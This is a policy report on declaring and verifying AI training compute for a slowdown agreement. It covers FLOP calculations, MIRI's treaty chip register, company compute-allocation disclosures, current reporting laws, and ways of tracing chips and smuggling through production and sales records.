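# Declaring and locating AI training compute for a slowdown: reported figures, intelligence and the incentive to tell the truth

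## Why a slowdown would count chips

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialised processors, and the companies that build the most capable systems need very large numbers of them. Computing power, or compute, is therefore an important part of proposals to slow AI development by agreement, including Plan A by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. A slowdown would limit how fast companies develop frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at or near the best current level. A pause would stop some defined part of that work for a time. If the parties set either one as a limit on compute, they need to know how many AI chips each company and state holds, where the chips are and what they are being used for. Much of that knowledge would start from a declaration, a formal statement in which the owner reports this information, and an owner who plans to break the agreement has a reason to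 lie in it.

### Chips, operations and units

An AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training creates or improves a model by running it on large amounts of data and adjusting the weights. Inference runs a finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Both consist mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, and companies buy AI chips for this work, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend processors. The same chips can often do both, so a data centre may serve customers one month and train a new model the next, with no change visible from the street.

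Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. To get the total, they multiply the number of chips, the top speed of each chip, the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice, and the running time. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second in a number format that developers often use for training. If a company runs 10,000 of them for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of top speed, the total is 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million, or about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Half as many chips would reach the same total in 200 days, so the size of a run is not enough to determine how many chips the company has.

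Most large owners hold several makes and generations of chip. Analysts add them up in H100-equivalents, so a chip with half the computing power of an H100 counts as 0.5. The conversion is rough, because chips also differ in memory and in how fast they pass data to one another, and a chip that does poorly at training can still do well at inference. Negotiators would have to agree on a conversion table, and each side would presumably argue for one that makes its own stock look small. The natural unit for use over time is the chip-hour, which is one chip running for one hour.

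### What makes chips countable

Besides hardware, a frontier model depends on data, code and the ideas of the people who write the code, all of which fit on a disk or in someone's head. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists of the UN Scientific Advisory Board, gives the standard case for monitoring compute instead. Frontier training requires compute, and the amount used has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Chips are physical, so a government can withhold them, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. Inspectors can also measure chips, and few firms make them. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, so a count could begin at a small number of factories.

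Buying and housing AI chips in large numbers also leaves traces, because the chips are expensive and use a lot of power. An H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars and draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them cost several billion dollars and need up to 70 megawatts before cooling and networking.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not yet been peer reviewed, considered electricity and algorithms as alternatives to counting chips. Electricity has so many other uses that inspectors would have to check factories and households to account for it. Algorithms and stored data take up too little space to find. AI chips are bulky enough to locate and specialised enough that checking them leaves most of the economy alone.

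The case for counting chips has limits, and some of them get worse with time. Chip makers produce more and faster chips each year, and programmers find ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations, so a fixed quantity of hidden compute can produce an increasingly capable model. Baker and colleagues conclude that no regime is likely to block a given level of compute or capability indefinitely, but they think verification can be used to monitor the frontier and allow time to develop defences. They also restrict their proposals to "large-scale" use, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months, because checks on smaller quantities would have to cover ordinary computers and be far more precise. They concede that small deployments of a frontier model might be dangerous too. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also notes that a developer can avoid location-based checks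 by renting data centres in another jurisdiction.

### Three kinds of limit

"Limiting compute" can refer to quite different rules, and the rule determines which facts the parties have to establish.

A ceiling on single training runs forbids anyone to train a model with more than a set number of FLOP. To enforce it, inspectors need to know what counts as one run and the total FLOP for each large run. A developer could train a model up to the limit, save the weights, and resume a month later under another name, so inspectors have to count all the compute that went into a model over its whole history. If C is the ceiling, s the chip's top speed, u the fraction of it achieved and t the time available, a violator needs at least C / (s × u × t) chips. For a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, with H100s at 40% of top speed, a violator would need about 8,000 chips for a year, or nearly 100,000 for a month.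 An undeclared room with 200 chips therefore couldn't be used to break the ceiling on any useful timescale. The bigger problem is that, as Baker and colleagues warn, a rule of the form "fewer than X FLOP" may fail to capture the harmful capabilities that policymakers want to prevent.

A cap on the share of compute spent on AI research responds to the fear that AI systems will take over designing their successors and progress will run out of control. Fist, Khan and colleagues describe a policy of this general type in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The policy would define thresholds at which automated AI research probably becomes dangerous, and give any company that passes one incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. They are not certain that such pacing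 would do more good than harm, but they recommend preparing for it. A cap would set a number for that shift. Because the capped share is research chip-hours divided by all chip-hours, inspectors must know the company's whole compute allocation, which it might set out in a regular report.

A company has a reason to misreport both parts of the fraction. Under a 20% cap, a company with 100 million chip-hours a month may use 20 million for research. If it claims 125 million, its allowance rises to 25 million, so it gains by overstating its chips, whereas under most other limits it would gain by hiding them. Mislabelling research as other work is probably easier. When an AI system writes code for the next model, the chips are running inference, much as they do when it writes code for a paying customer, so the hardware alone does not show the purpose. Someone has to check who asked for the work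 and why, and decide how to classify an experiment that serves both safety and capabilities.

The bluntest rule is a shutdown, in which owners switch off all their AI chips or an agreed fraction of them. Inspectors need not see code, data or weights, because it no longer matters what the chips would have computed, and they can learn much of what they want to know about a given site from a power meter. But they need a nearly complete inventory, because any chip missing from it can keep running, and that chip becomes more valuable to its owner while competitors' chips are idle. A shutdown is also the most expensive of the three rules, since chips that train models also serve customers. Baker and colleagues mention temporary pauses of whole clusters (large groups of chips under one owner's control) among the costlier steps an inspecting party might demand when it finds ambiguous signs of a violation.

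### Two questions for every check

Whatever the rule, an inspecting party must check whether the uses the owner declared are true and within the rules, and whether any uses or whole sites were left undeclared. Baker and colleagues built their framework on this distinction, starting from one that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear material. A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and declares 80,000 of them, all as serving customers. The declaration is incomplete because it omits 20,000 chips, and it is also incorrect if some of the 80,000 are training a new model. Chips or uses that a declaration should include but does not are called undeclared compute, and a developer who builds AI on them in breach of an agreement is running a covert project.

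Each question has two parts. For declared compute, the inspecting party has to confirm that the owner did the work it described and that the rules allowed it. An owner might openly report a forbidden training run and hope that nobody notices. For undeclared compute, the owner might use known chips for unreported work, or might hold chips at unknown places, either in a separate building or in an unreported part of a known data centre.

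Inspectors who know about a set of chips can, in principle, detect unreported use of them by subtraction. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the owner accounts for 5 million in training and 2 million in inference, 200,000 chip-hours are missing, equivalent to running the whole cluster for 20 hours. The chips may have been idle or broken, but the owner has to show that. Inspectors cannot do this calculation for chips at unknown locations, because they do not know the total chip-hours available.

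If all declared uses comply and no undeclared large-scale uses exist, then all large-scale uses comply. This logic holds whether or not the paper's technical proposals work, and many of them depend on devices that engineers have yet to build. A violator can either lie about declared chips or hide undeclared ones, and will choose whichever is less likely to be detected. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a false statement about declared chips and a 20% chance of finding a hidden site, they have about a 20% chance of catching a careful cheat. Baker and colleagues add that a violator may instead combine a little unreported use of declared chips with a few undeclared chips, each too small to trigger a check. They propose leaving a margin, for instance by setting the threshold for each check at half of what the agreement as a whole allows.

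The three limits depend on completeness and correctness to different degrees. A shutdown depends above all on completeness. A research cap depends heavily on correctness, since a company could list every chip as required and still misdescribe the work. A training ceiling depends on both, but only for clusters large enough to breach it.

### The political setting in late 2026

Calls for a slowdown reached company heads and governments in the second half of 2026. In July 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (reprinted in full in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), which OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not yet ask for a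 slowdown or for any declaration of compute. In September Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies must slow the growth of capabilities without halting training. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit could be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. None of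 these steps or principles itself requires companies to declare chips, although evaluators with an employee's access could presumably look at a company's compute records.

Governments have asked for less than a count of chips. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its four commitments, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, cover internal controls on how models behave, an internal team to oversee the controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord is voluntary and creates no common government-appointed auditor. Reuters reported that at a follow-up meeting in December the companies agreed to have the team and the auditor in place by 31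 December 2026 and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a first committee review by the January date. Neither the commitments nor the reported milestones require anyone to declare compute. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a hotline for reporting incidents, but the hotline does not oblige either government to state how many chips it has. Discussion of chips between the two countries is mainly about withholding them. Amodei wants Washington to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off remote access from China to data centres, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The commentator Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown and that the Chinese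 newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI. An American request for China's chip figures might well meet the same suspicion.

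## What firms and states would declare

No government has yet demanded a full declaration of AI compute, but two groups have drafted what one might contain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a model treaty under which states would register their AI chips with an international body. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. The AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, published a scheme in November 2026 under which each company would regularly report how it divides its compute. The treaty mainly covers hardware and the scheme mainly covers use, so a slowdown would probably need parts of both.

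### Field by field

Firms and states would first declare the type and number of chips at each site. Inspectors need the type to convert the count into H100-equivalents. Serial numbers let inspectors catch an owner who shows them the same racks at two sites, and match each chip to its maker's sales records.

AI companies rent many of their chips, which complicates the entries for owner and site. If a cloud company and its tenant both declare the same 50,000 chips, the national total is 50,000 too high, and if each leaves the declaration to the other, the total omits them. A usable form would therefore name the owner, the operator and any large tenant. The cloud company could fill in much of the tenant's part. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) found that providers already hold billing records and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. A provider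 could probably use these to distinguish a large training run from inference and add up the compute the run used. It would need direct access to the customer's code and data to tell what data the customer trained on.

A site's power capacity roughly limits how many chips it can run. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts once its share of the server, networking and cooling is included, so a site with a 140-megawatt supply can run about 100,000. If the owner declares 50,000, inspectors will want to know what the other 70 megawatts are for.

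The network links between chips show what a cluster could do, regardless of what it is doing on the day of a visit. Scher and colleagues point out that, with the methods of 2025, chips exchange far more data during training than during inference. A cluster with slow connections can therefore serve customers but is of little use for training a large model.

The remaining fields record the chip-hours used for each purpose and the total FLOP of each large training run. Software can log chip-hours automatically, but engineers have to calculate the FLOP total, and two honest engineers can get quite different answers for the same run.

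### Calculating the size of a run

The formula from the previous section can be written as:

total FLOP = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

If a company trains a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), and each chip averages 40% of its peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, the total is 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000, or about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

The company can read the number of chips and the running time from its records, but it has to measure the share of peak, known as utilisation. At 30% the total falls to 2.3 × 10^26, and at 50% it rises to 3.9 × 10^26. The total also depends on whether the average includes downtime, since large runs crash and restart. If the chips spent ten of the 90 days waiting for repairs and the 40% covers only the working days, the true total is about 2.8 × 10^26.

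The number format can make a larger difference. Chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits, and an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If the company trains in 8-bit format at 40% of that higher peak, it performs 6.2 × 10^26 operations with the same chips in the same 90 days. If the rules count each 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, the total is 3.1 × 10^26 again. Scher and colleagues propose that developers count both ways, as 16-bit equivalents and as plain operations in the format used, and report the higher figure. A developer then could not make a run look smaller by choosing a format with fewer bits.

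The reported figure also depends on where a run begins and ends. Developers usually train a model in stages, starting with pre-training on a very large body of data, followed by post-training, which refines the model for particular tasks. If the company in the example spends 70 days on pre-training and 20 on post-training, it could report one run of 2.4 × 10^26 and another of 0.7 × 10^26. If it splits the work into four equal runs under separate names, each comes to 7.8 × 10^25, below the 10^26 that American lawmakers have used as a threshold. The MIRI draft defines a training run as any process that adjusts a model's parameters (its weights and similar values), including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for good training settings. Using a finished model to generate training data for its successor adjusts no parameters, so on a plain reading it would not count. The European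 Commission's 2025 guidelines do include the generation of such synthetic data.

An auditor can check the result by working from the model instead of the hardware. Standard training takes about six operations per token (a fragment of text) for each weight in use, so a model that uses a trillion weights and trains on 52 trillion tokens needs about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The two methods rarely agree exactly, partly because chips may repeat some calculations to save memory. But a twofold gap probably means someone used the wrong peak or left out a stage.

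### MIRI's treaty register

The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. The company in the example would pass the higher limit in about seven hours. Scher and colleagues set the limit slightly below what developers used for near-frontier models in mid-2025, because better algorithms keep increasing what developers can achieve with the same amount of compute. They estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The international body could change the thresholds, but the United States or China could veto a change.

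Developers would need permission for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The state would report each run before it starts and provide all the training code, access to all the training data, and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Nobody would have to report runs below 10^22 FLOP.

To make these limits enforceable, each state would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to register every "covered chip cluster" on its territory and bring it into a declared facility. A cluster falls under the rule if it has more computing power than 16 H100s, or more memory than 16 H100s, which is 1,280 gigabytes. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second connect them, or if they work together on a task. Three standard servers with eight H100s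 each would be a covered cluster if they stood in one building. For each cluster the state would declare:

- its location
- the type and quantity of chips
- serial numbers or other identifiers, where these exist
- the network links between the chips

The state would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until the international body had certified their destruction. Otherwise a government could explain missing chips by claiming they had been thrown away. The required fields do not include owners or power capacity, although the draft suggests measuring power as one way to monitor a site.

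The registration threshold is 16 chips because of how long a violator would need with that many. Using 8-bit numbers at 50% of peak, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where a run must be reported, and two years to reach 10^24, where it is banned. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few private individuals own that many.

The low threshold creates a lot of administrative work, however. Universities, hospitals and medium-sized firms can all own a few servers of this kind, and a government acting in good faith could easily miss some of them in 120 days. The other side would then have to decide whether gaps in the first register reflected poor record-keeping or concealment. Scher and colleagues expect the threshold to be hard to enforce. They mention a staged alternative in which states would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days, those with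 more than 10,000 in the following thirty days, and smaller sites later. They note that this would also give a state more time to hide chips.

The register contains no regular breakdown of chip-hours by purpose. The treaty would let the international body require operators to declare their workloads (the individual jobs their chips run). The body could also rerun some of them to check the declarations. But the main aim is to distinguish training from inference, since Scher and colleagues judged that the AI systems of August 2025 weren't capable enough for inference to speed up AI research much. They expected monitoring to become harder as models improved. A company whose models now write code and run experiments for the next generation could do a good deal of AI research on chips that a check for training alone would clear because they were running inference.

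### The company's log

The AI Futures Project designed its scheme to address that problem. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes "verified compute allocation disclosures", which a company would publish perhaps every two weeks after an outside auditor had checked them. The company would first build a database that accounts for every chip-hour it uses. Each entry would record the chip type, the time and who started the job, along with details that depend on the kind of work.

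For research and development, the log identifies the code and the datasets. For inference, it records which model ran, how many tokens it processed and usually the transcript, unless a customer's contract forbids the company to keep one. An entry for customer work also records whether the output is later used for training. When one model monitors other jobs for misuse or misbehaviour, its entry lists those jobs.

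Links between log entries matter because AI agents now start many jobs themselves. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to improve a training method, and the agent launches 200 small experiments. The log would link each experiment to the agent that started it and to that agent's own inference, so an auditor could count both the experiments and the inference as research.

The company next uses AI and human reviewers to sort the entries into capabilities work and everything else. Dean and Larsen define capabilities work broadly, as anything that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. It includes experimenting on algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and running internal inference that supports any of these. They admit that they can't define it crisply, but they think the boundary need not be exact as long as a company can't get large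 capability gains from compute it has put in another category. Spare chips, broken hardware and new racks not yet in use go into a separate idle category.

The published report would contain the percentages, the method, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and an estimated error rate. The company would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen in proportion to the compute they used. If one mislabelled project used 10% of the compute outside that category, a sample of 30 independent draws would have about a 96% chance of including it. For a project that used 1%, the chance would be only 26%. A reader would still have to recognise that the project was mislabelled.

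A second version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), gives a full breakdown for an imaginary company before and after a slowdown:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer work that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer work | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
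| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together give the share that a cap would limit, which falls from 66% to 20%. The 1% in the second row is the difference between the 20% total and the 19% for research. Customer work that feeds back into training counts toward this share because a company could otherwise get training data from chips it had nominally assigned to customers. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, which would reduce the financial loss.

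A company that cuts capabilities work from 66% to 20% of its compute, but expands its total compute 3.3-fold, does as much capabilities work as before. Readers of the disclosure would therefore need to know the company's total compute as well as the shares. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, likewise thinks that nearly every slowdown proposal requires auditors to verify a company's stock of chips as well as its allocation. A hardware register like MIRI's would help an auditor check that the declared stock is complete.

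Three months earlier, the same group had tried to avoid classifying research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving about 5% for capabilities. Companies would publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions, so an auditor would mostly check that they had published it. A company that did capabilities research under the safety label would reveal its discoveries to competitors. But researchers may then keep their best production code out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant to the systems people use. The November scheme lets companies keep more secrets but depends more on someone classifying the work correctly.

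### Adding up unlike chips

The two designs convert a mixed stock of chips into one unit in different ways. Scher and colleagues write the conversion into the treaty. They multiply a chip's peak operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it processes, which gives an H100 a score of 15,824. The score is almost the same for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, because the chip can process twice as many 8-bit numbers per second. They also specify the peak without "sparsity", a technique for skipping zeros that lets manufacturers advertise a figure about twice as high. Apart from the memory limit for clusters, the conversion is based only on speed.

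The company scheme uses what Larsen and Dean call "quality-adjusted GPU-hours", and each company would publish the conversion ratios it applied. The adjustment accounts for differences between chips that peak speed doesn't capture, some of them large. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, compared chips by how many requests they could serve at once when running AI agents. By that measure one Nvidia GB300 is worth eight H200s (the H200 is an improved H100), although its lead in peak 8-bit operations is much smaller, according to the Russian trade-press article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, made up 73% of world capacity for this kind of inference in mid-2026 but only 50% of peak operations.

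The same company could pass or fail a cap depending on the ratio used to convert between chips. Suppose it has 100,000 H200s doing capabilities research and 50,000 GB300s serving customers. If a GB300 counts as eight H200s, the customer chips equal 400,000 H200s and research uses 20% of the company's compute. If it counts as 2.5, which is roughly its advantage in peak 8-bit operations, they equal 125,000 and research uses 44%.

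Using the inference measure for everything would have problems too, because Epoch's score only estimates a chip's potential. When Epoch tested the GB300 with an actual model, Kimi K3, the chip achieved about half the predicted throughput. A fixed formula based on peak speed is cruder, but an inspector can calculate the result from a data sheet and the owner has little room to dispute it, so it is probably the better choice for a register of hardware. For a cap on research, it would be better for regulators to set the ratios themselves, since publishing them lets outsiders see a company's choice but doesn't stop the company from picking a convenient one.

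### Reporting duties already in law

Existing laws require parts of such a declaration, and the European Union's AI Act comes closest for training runs. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute. It must also keep technical documentation that includes the training compute, training time and energy use, and provide it on request to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine companies that supply incorrect figures. The Act does not require routine checks of the FLOP figure against data-centre records or create a register of AI chips.

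American state laws use compute mainly to decide which developers they cover. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The largest of these developers must publish a safety framework, and all of them must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but none has to file a compute total or a list of chips. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses a training threshold to define its scope. In practice, each developer calculates its own total and decides whether the law applies to it. Dean and Larsen would nevertheless start with SB 53 because they want a channel with penalties for misreporting. Companies would include the allocation disclosure in their safety frameworks, and it would move to financial filings or a dedicated regulation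 as soon as possible.

A broader US federal rule, Executive Order 14110, was signed by President Biden in October 2023 and revoked by President Trump in January 2025. It required companies to tell the federal government when they trained models using more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who acquired or held a very large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power to the Department of Commerce. The threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations per second, which is the peak performance of the 100,000 chips in the worked example and more than 6,000 times MIRI's limit. The order also directed Commerce to make cloud providers identify foreign customers and report any who trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that neither the order nor the proposed EU law had practical means of detecting violations, such as robust spot checks.

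The newest American rule covers data centres outside the United States that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls, issued it on 16 November 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, suppliers now need a licence to ship chips to any such data centre that gives Chinese firms access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. The bureau may treat a data centre that refuses to answer questions about its customers as a potential violator. Exporters must also report monthly on certain shipments to American-owned buyers in five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. The rule exempts compute used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose the next video in an app, so the bureau will have to judge what chips are used for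 as well as where they are. ChinaTalk regards both the checking of that exemption and the enforcement of the rule as open questions.

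## Checking declared chips against production and sales

None of these laws makes companies list all their chips, but their suppliers already hold many of the figures. Without entering a data centre, an inspecting party can use company accounts, customs forms and factory records to estimate how many chips a company or country should have, then compare the estimate with the declaration. How much it learns depends on the error in the estimate, which is fairly small for Nvidia's total output and very large for the number of chips in China.

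### From wafers to a national stock

A chip factory prints circuits on wafers, which are discs of silicon, and cuts them into dies. A packaging plant then joins one or more dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds them data fast enough for AI work. The packaging plant's output is:

chips = packaging wafers × chips per wafer × share that pass testing

If a plant processes 10,000 packaging wafers a month with 15 chips on each, and 95% of the chips pass testing, it makes 142,500 working chips. At 85% it makes 127,500, so an inspector who has to guess the pass rate could be wrong by 15,000 chips a month. The inspector can also estimate how many chips the supply of dies and HBM would allow. Every chip of this kind needs packaging, dies and HBM, so if nobody has a stockpile, the industry can't have produced more chips than the lowest of the three estimates.

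Epoch AI has made a related calculation for chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It starts from estimated sales, works out the wafers, memory and packaging they would need, and compares that with what suppliers could provide. Some of the supply figures come from company accounts. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from its 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025, which is about 400,000 wafers at an assumed price of $20,000 each. Plausible prices range from $17,000 to $22,000, which gives 364,000 to 471,000 wafers. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 385,000.

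Inspectors would do better to check the number of AI chips against advanced packaging and HBM than against wafers. The four designers used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced wafers in 2025, so a factory could make many extra AI dies without visibly changing its wafer total. The same four used about 87% of TSMC's advanced packaging and 90% of the world's HBM, so a large batch of unrecorded chips would be harder to hide in those totals.

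They would also have to agree on the date from which a chip counts. Dies leave the factory about ten weeks before the finished chip is sold, and packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. Finished chips can also wait much longer for a buyer. Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025. In April 2025, American export rules had left it with 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. A count based on sales would omit all these chips, even though they were ready to use.

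The sales figures also contain errors. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales by dividing its revenue from AI chips by the likely price of each model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The estimated total is only 2% too low because the two errors partly cancel. But a Blackwell chip counts for about 2.5 H100s, so the estimate is about 7% too low in H100-equivalents. Nvidia is the best-documented maker, and estimates for Google, which does not publish how many TPUs it buys, are probably less accurate.

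World output says nothing about who has the chips. Nvidia supplies companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which build the chips into servers and sell these to data-centre operators directly or through intermediaries, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). An inspector therefore has to match the records of the chip maker, the server maker, any distributor and the final buyer, ideally by serial number. For a whole country the account is:

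expected stock = opening stock + domestic production + imports − exports − chips destroyed

Suppose a country starts the year with 900,000 chips, receives 500,000 from all sources, ships 40,000 abroad and can prove that it destroyed 60,000. It should then have 1.3 million. If it declares 1.24 million, it has to explain why another 60,000 are missing, and the obvious explanation is that they broke. Epoch AI assumes that a chip typically lasts three to six years, which is too wide a range to show whether that many would have broken.

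While sales grow this fast, retired chips don't affect the total much. Only 19% of Nvidia's revenue from AI chips between February 2022 and October 2025 came from the first two years of that period. If a pause also stopped chip production, however, failures would become the main change in the stock and a convenient excuse for missing chips, so MIRI's rule on certifying destroyed chips would matter more.

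### Following chips instead of searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that tracing chips through production and sales would be more reliable than looking for data centres and counting the chips inside, mainly because developers are learning to train one model across several sites. A violator who needs 100,000 chips could spread them over 20 sites with 5,000 each, and a government could afford this even if it cost 30% more. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. It would not stand out, because the world already has about 500 data centres with more than 10 megawatts.

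Searching for buildings would also take inspectors to many places with no AI chips. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, ordinary computing used more than 80% of data-centre power, and some data centres housed governments' classified networks. Governments would resist opening those buildings to foreigners. By contrast, a count of newly made chips could start at fewer than 20 factories.

The argument depends a good deal on training being possible across many sites. If a forbidden model still needed 50,000 chips in one place, Scher and Thiergart concede that searching for the building might work. They also think focusing on data centres may be enough for a government regulating its own companies, and they recommend that an international agreement use both methods.

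Counting chips at the factory misses the millions that companies sold before anyone kept a central register. Those chips become a smaller share of the total as production continues. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts 660,000 H100-equivalents at about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship another 23 million in 2026. A register that started with the chips made in January 2026 would therefore cover about half of the world's AI computing power within a year. If a slowdown cut chip production, the older, unregistered chips would remain a larger share of the total for longer.

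### How chips leave the record

Most of the evidence on missing chips comes from American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers usually begin with a sale that looks normal. According to Epoch AI, the US Justice Department has charged several Supermicro employees with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company, which then sent servers on to China through brokers. Prosecutors allege that the front company had nowhere to store or use so many machines. They give a firm figure only for the servers that reached China in April and May 2025, which were worth $510 million.

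An inspector would have to follow the servers past the first buyer to see anything odd in such a sale. Doing so can reveal discrepancies like the one at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unexplained.

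The chips may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or waiting for installation. American and Singaporean authorities were investigating Megaspeed in October 2025, according to the OECD's *US and Singapore Investigate Megaspeed for Alleged Illegal Supply* (2025). According to Thairath Online's account of Bloomberg's reporting, Megaspeed denied the allegations, and Malaysia, where the company has its main data centres, said only that it was monitoring compliance. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China.

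The New York Times had earlier alleged that Megaspeed either re-exported chips to China or made them available to Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion*. Inspectors checking a register would find re-exported chips missing from the declared site, but any chips rented to Chinese companies would still be there. Inspectors would notice the rental only if the declaration named large tenants.

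The Information reported in December 2024 that Nvidia had asked Supermicro and Dell to verify that buyers in Southeast Asia still had their servers. It also reported that some buyers had passed such inspections by copying the serial numbers of servers they had sent away and attaching them to other machines. Counting labels is therefore weak evidence, and inspectors would need to read each serial number from the chip itself or compare it with other sites' records. According to Fortune, Singapore's fraud investigation into servers that may have contained Nvidia chips began with an anonymous tip rather than a discrepancy in accounts.

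Epoch AI combined the results of two methods to estimate how many chips smugglers brought into China in total. One method starts from known cases of diversion, in which chips left the legal supply chain. These cases range from a college student with six chips to the Supermicro case with about 80,000, and add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro accounts for 141,000 of these and Megaspeed for 111,000, so nearly nine-tenths of the known-case total comes from two cases that no court had decided when Epoch AI published in April 2026. Epoch AI cites a plea deal for only one case, which covers 1,776 H100s.

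Epoch AI then lowers the total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and raises it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that journalists and investigators find about 25% of what smugglers divert, partly because that is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion. It gives a plausible range of 10% to 80%, although a note in the same report puts the upper end at 60%. The estimate depends largely on this detection rate. If 150,000 H100-equivalents remain after discounting doubtful allegations, the true total is about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25% and 1.5 million at 10%. Epoch AI's simulations for this method give almost the same range, from 180,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of about 530,000.

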